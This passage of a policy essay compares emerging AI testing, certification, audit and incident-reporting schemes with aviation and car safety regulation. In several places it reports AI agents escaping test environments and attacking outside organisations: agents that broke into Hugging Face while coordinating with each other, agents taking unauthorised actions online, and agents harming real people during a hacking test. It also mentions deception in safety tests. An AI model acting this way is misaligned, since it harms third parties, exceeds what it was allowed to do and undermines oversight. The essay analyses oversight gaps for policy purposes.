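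Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. Four came from the same exercise, so an evaluator who left that exercise out could have run many more tests without learning of the problem. The 3/n formula assumes that failures are independent, and these plainly were not.

Taylor mentions reports that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British safety evaluation in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions online.

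Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in its tests. If so, the test conditions were more dangerous than the product, and developers can fix much of the problem by containing their tests properly. Test aircraft are dangerous too, so US rules require flight tests to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. A similar rule for AI could require someone to check that the test environment is isolated before a hacking test begins, and to monitor the test while it runs.

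An American bill shows how easily lawmakers can leave testing out of reporting rules. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models if the government ordered it. Developers would also have to report certain serious events, but only those outside structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in its sponsors cited. The draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the incident, which may explain the gap.

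Developers also use their models before releasing them. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of outside regulators' view, partly to develop the next models. Boeing could not carry passengers on an aircraft still waiting for its type certificate, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write much of its software. Because of this internal use, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company.

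METR, an outside evaluator, has now attempted part of such an audit. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Newsroom America reports the result as a possible doubling of the pace. METR saw confidential evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning as they could check the NTSB's published findings on the 787 battery.

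## What have AI testing schemes borrowed so far?

AI testing schemes have copied the grades, certificates and audits of older industries, but very little of what those industries do after an accident. By late 2026, a company could get a UL certificate for an AI product, and governments had tested dozens of models before release. But no law in the United States or the EU required developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. When models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, the developers ran most of the investigations.

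### Grades for models and companies

The closest match to a star rating is AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Its main test covers 12 kinds of hazard and has 24,000 prompts in each language. Half of the prompts are public so that developers can practise, and the official test uses the other half, which is secret. A group of AI models marks the answers.

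Four of the five grades depend on how a system compares with a reference system. A reference system that gave unacceptable answers to 2 percent of the 12,000 secret prompts would do so on 240 of them.

| Grade | Unacceptable answers | Number in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1 percent of all answers | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Under half the reference system's number | 12 to 119 |
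| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | Over 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | Over 3 times the reference | Over 720 |

MLCommons can make the scale harder by choosing a safer reference system, without writing new questions. But a buyer cannot tell from a "Good" grade how often a system fails, which in this example could be 3 percent of the time. No system has earned "Excellent", so AILuminate does not yet have the problem of American car ratings, where most models get five stars.

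The main test uses single questions and answers, so it leaves out harms that develop over a long conversation. It also leaves out prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, which a draft companion test includes. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems were "Very Good" in the ordinary test used as the companion test's baseline. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, which is reasonable for a draft but means that buyers can't use the ratings.

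The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies, using public material and a survey that five of them answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The 37 indicators cover whistleblower policies and military work as well as benchmark results and outside testing. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a model safer.

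Like star ratings, these grades can make a trivial difference look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.30 would have kept it at a C+. That gap of 0.02 is almost certainly smaller than the disagreement between the experts whose grades the institute averages, but outsiders cannot check because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

### Certificates for AI products

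UL Solutions, UL's testing company, now certifies products that contain AI. Its *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* lists possible uses from circuit breakers to customer-service chatbots. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which lets certification begin before a formal standard exists. It is meant to be used alongside the product's ordinary standard, and covers reliability, bias, privacy and record-keeping.

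In March, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for an energy management system made by Qcells and a building management platform made by Omniconn. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* describes the first evaluation. UL Solutions compared Qcells' documents with the requirements and checked that staff followed the documented processes. It also watched demonstrations of the product, including how it behaves when something goes wrong. Qcells performed some of the tests itself.

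The certificate covers a single component, which proposes plans for using energy in a data centre. A human operator has to approve each plan before it affects any equipment. Certification suits narrow products like this one, so the certificate is weak evidence that UL 3115 would work for a chatbot that can discuss anything.

UL 3115 also differs from the traditional UL mark in how the certifier works. UL's inspectors visit kettle factories without notice, but UL Solutions describes no equivalent for AI. In its early decades, UL refused to consult on products that had failed. UL Solutions now offers "remediation support" as part of the evaluation and sells advice on AI development separately. Helping a customer fix a fault may well make the product safer, but it also gives the certifier a stake in the product passing.

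UL 4600, an older voluntary standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive themselves. To meet it, a developer must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The standard does not set a pass mark for a driving test. This approach is closer to aircraft certification than to testing an appliance such as a kettle, and like aircraft certification, it can miss a hazard that the developer did not think of.

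*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an earlier paper on using UL 4600 for drones and air taxis. That paper describes safety management as most vulnerable where a company combines products from different suppliers. Many AI products are built this way, on a general-purpose model that another company trained and can change.

### A certificate linked to insurance

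The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. AIUC's business is certification, auditing and insurance for such agents, according to Schellman, an auditing firm that AIUC has accredited.

Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service, counts 51 requirements. Auditors review a company's controls once a year, and testing takes place at least quarterly. LRQA, a certification company that works with AIUC, says the testing includes thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. LRQA also names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* adds the programming assistant Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey, whose product passed more than 3,000 evaluations.

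Repeating the tests every quarter suits products that keep changing. But Schellman, Cabahu and LRQA all sell services connected with AIUC-1, and their figures measure how much testing is done, not whether certified agents fail less often. Even if Harvey's evaluations had been a random sample of real use, passing 3,000 would show only that failures were rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

According to LRQA, ElevenLabs' certificate made possible the first insurance policy for AI voice agents. Because it sells insurance, AIUC has a reason to test strictly, as the fire insurers behind UL did. But it also writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, so it earns more when more companies pass. An insurer whose policy pays up to $10 million also loses the same amount whether a failure costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has much more reason to look for everyday failures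 than for catastrophic ones.

### Approval before release

The EU approves new types of car before anyone can sell them, but it does not approve general-purpose AI models in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have legal duties but can release a model without waiting for the Commission to test it, which makes the EU's system for AI more like American self-certification of cars.

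The Commission may soon use these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the law does not apply to this testing because of an exemption for research.

In the United States, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, criticises "overly burdensome regulation". The order tells agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The government can ask for access to a model up to 30 days before its developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. The government had considered 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing,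 though the analysis suggests that companies may find it risky to refuse.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework in August. But the White House did not publish it, as *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) points out. The government has good reason to keep some hacking tests secret, since developers could train models to pass them. It has less reason to hide who runs the tests and what happens when a model does badly. NHTSA's crash-test procedures are public, so carmakers and GAO could criticise them.

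Ten days after the order, the government showed it could also act after a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction ended after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

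The government's order to Anthropic had an effect resembling the grounding of an aircraft, but it followed a different process. Aviation regulators ground a type under published safety rules, and accident investigators publish their findings. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes that the government had not made its order public. Export controls also depend on who gets access to a product, so they are an awkward way to deal with a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

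Congress is considering stronger regulatory powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and that approval would resemble a type certificate.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or would do |
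|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Lets the Commission evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
| US executive order | In force, but voluntary for developers | Seeks access to models before release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Would require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Would set up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
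| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be the reverse of delegation at Boeing. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

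Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can find out what a model can do. Ordinary customers cannot get this access. But CAISI cannot buy an unreleased model, while car testers can buy a car whether or not its maker agrees.

Some tests have led to fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, and that it fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access, but found these flaws in the version already on sale. Britain's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 came out. It sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to fixes. A crash rating, by contrast, usually comes too late to change the car that the first buyers bought. Still, OpenAI chose which fixes to make and which to disclose.

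The British institute's access has also depended on American politics. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were publicly released on 22 September. By 12 October the US government had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the US government could ask Ford not to send cars to Euro NCAP, Euro NCAP could still buy them from a dealer.

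The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an accident in which agents in a hacking test took sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. It then paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work.

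### Audits

An audit can cover a company's security and decisions as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company tells the auditor | Yes |
| 2 | More confidential information, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
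| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | No |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

The levels address a weakness of safety marks, which look the same whether the certifier did the tests or only read the maker's account of them. But the levels are a proposal, and two of its co-authors work for AIUC and would benefit from more auditing. At the first level, an auditor could easily miss the kind of fault that the FAA missed on the 737 MAX.

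Brundage and colleagues also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. OSHA already does this for product laboratories, but the United States has no official equivalent for AI auditing.

Research on AI audits is not much further along. In a review published in August 2026, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. Nearly three quarters of these audits used an internal approach, and at most two of the 58 documents (fewer than 5 percent) referred to an established standard or certification. Aviation has used outside auditors and fixed standards for this kind of audit since the 1960s.

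These numbers probably make current practice look worse than it is. The researchers searched mainly academic databases in November 2024, before UL Solutions had certified anything under UL 3115. About two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose or similar models. The review is stronger evidence that the field had no agreed method than that companies were ignoring one.

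Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors therefore have little more than a year to agree on what a good audit is.

### Incident reports

California and New York have copied part of the system that collects warnings about cars. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes both laws. California's has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. It applies to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

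These laws could produce records of near misses, which AI evaluators badly need. But they cover only critical incidents, whereas NHTSA also collects ordinary complaints. A law limited to critical incidents would probably have missed the early complaints about GM's ignition switch.

The reports also go to state governments. The United States keeps national records of fatal road crashes but has no national count of people harmed by AI.

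### Parts that are missing

| Part of the older systems | Closest AI counterpart | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Crash ratings | AILuminate | Partly: graded and public, but based on single questions |
| Product certificates | UL 3115 and AIUC-1 | Fairly well for narrow products |
| Unannounced factory checks | Regular AIUC-1 tests; tests through ordinary customer accounts | Partly: customer accounts do not reveal how a company works |
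| Accredited laboratories | Auditors accredited by AIUC | Partly: a private company accredits them |
| Type certificates | The proposed MONITOR Act | None in US or EU law |
| Groundings and recalls | EU sales restrictions; US export controls | Partly: neither can recall a downloaded model |
| National records of deaths | State incident reports | Partly: critical incidents only |
| Independent accident investigators | None | None |

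No public body has the job of investigating failures of general-purpose AI models. This is the most important gap in what AI testing schemes have borrowed, because outsiders explained several of the failures that routine testing missed in other industries. The US National Transportation Safety Board did so for the Boeing 787's batteries, and it can also investigate crashes of driverless cars.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute each published an account of their own testing incidents. They deserve credit for this, but the first account of an accident is often incomplete. Hiscott and colleagues report that more details of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face emerged later, including that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together. Members of Congress demanded action to find out what had happened. After a plane crash, they would not have needed to, because the NTSB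 would already have been investigating.
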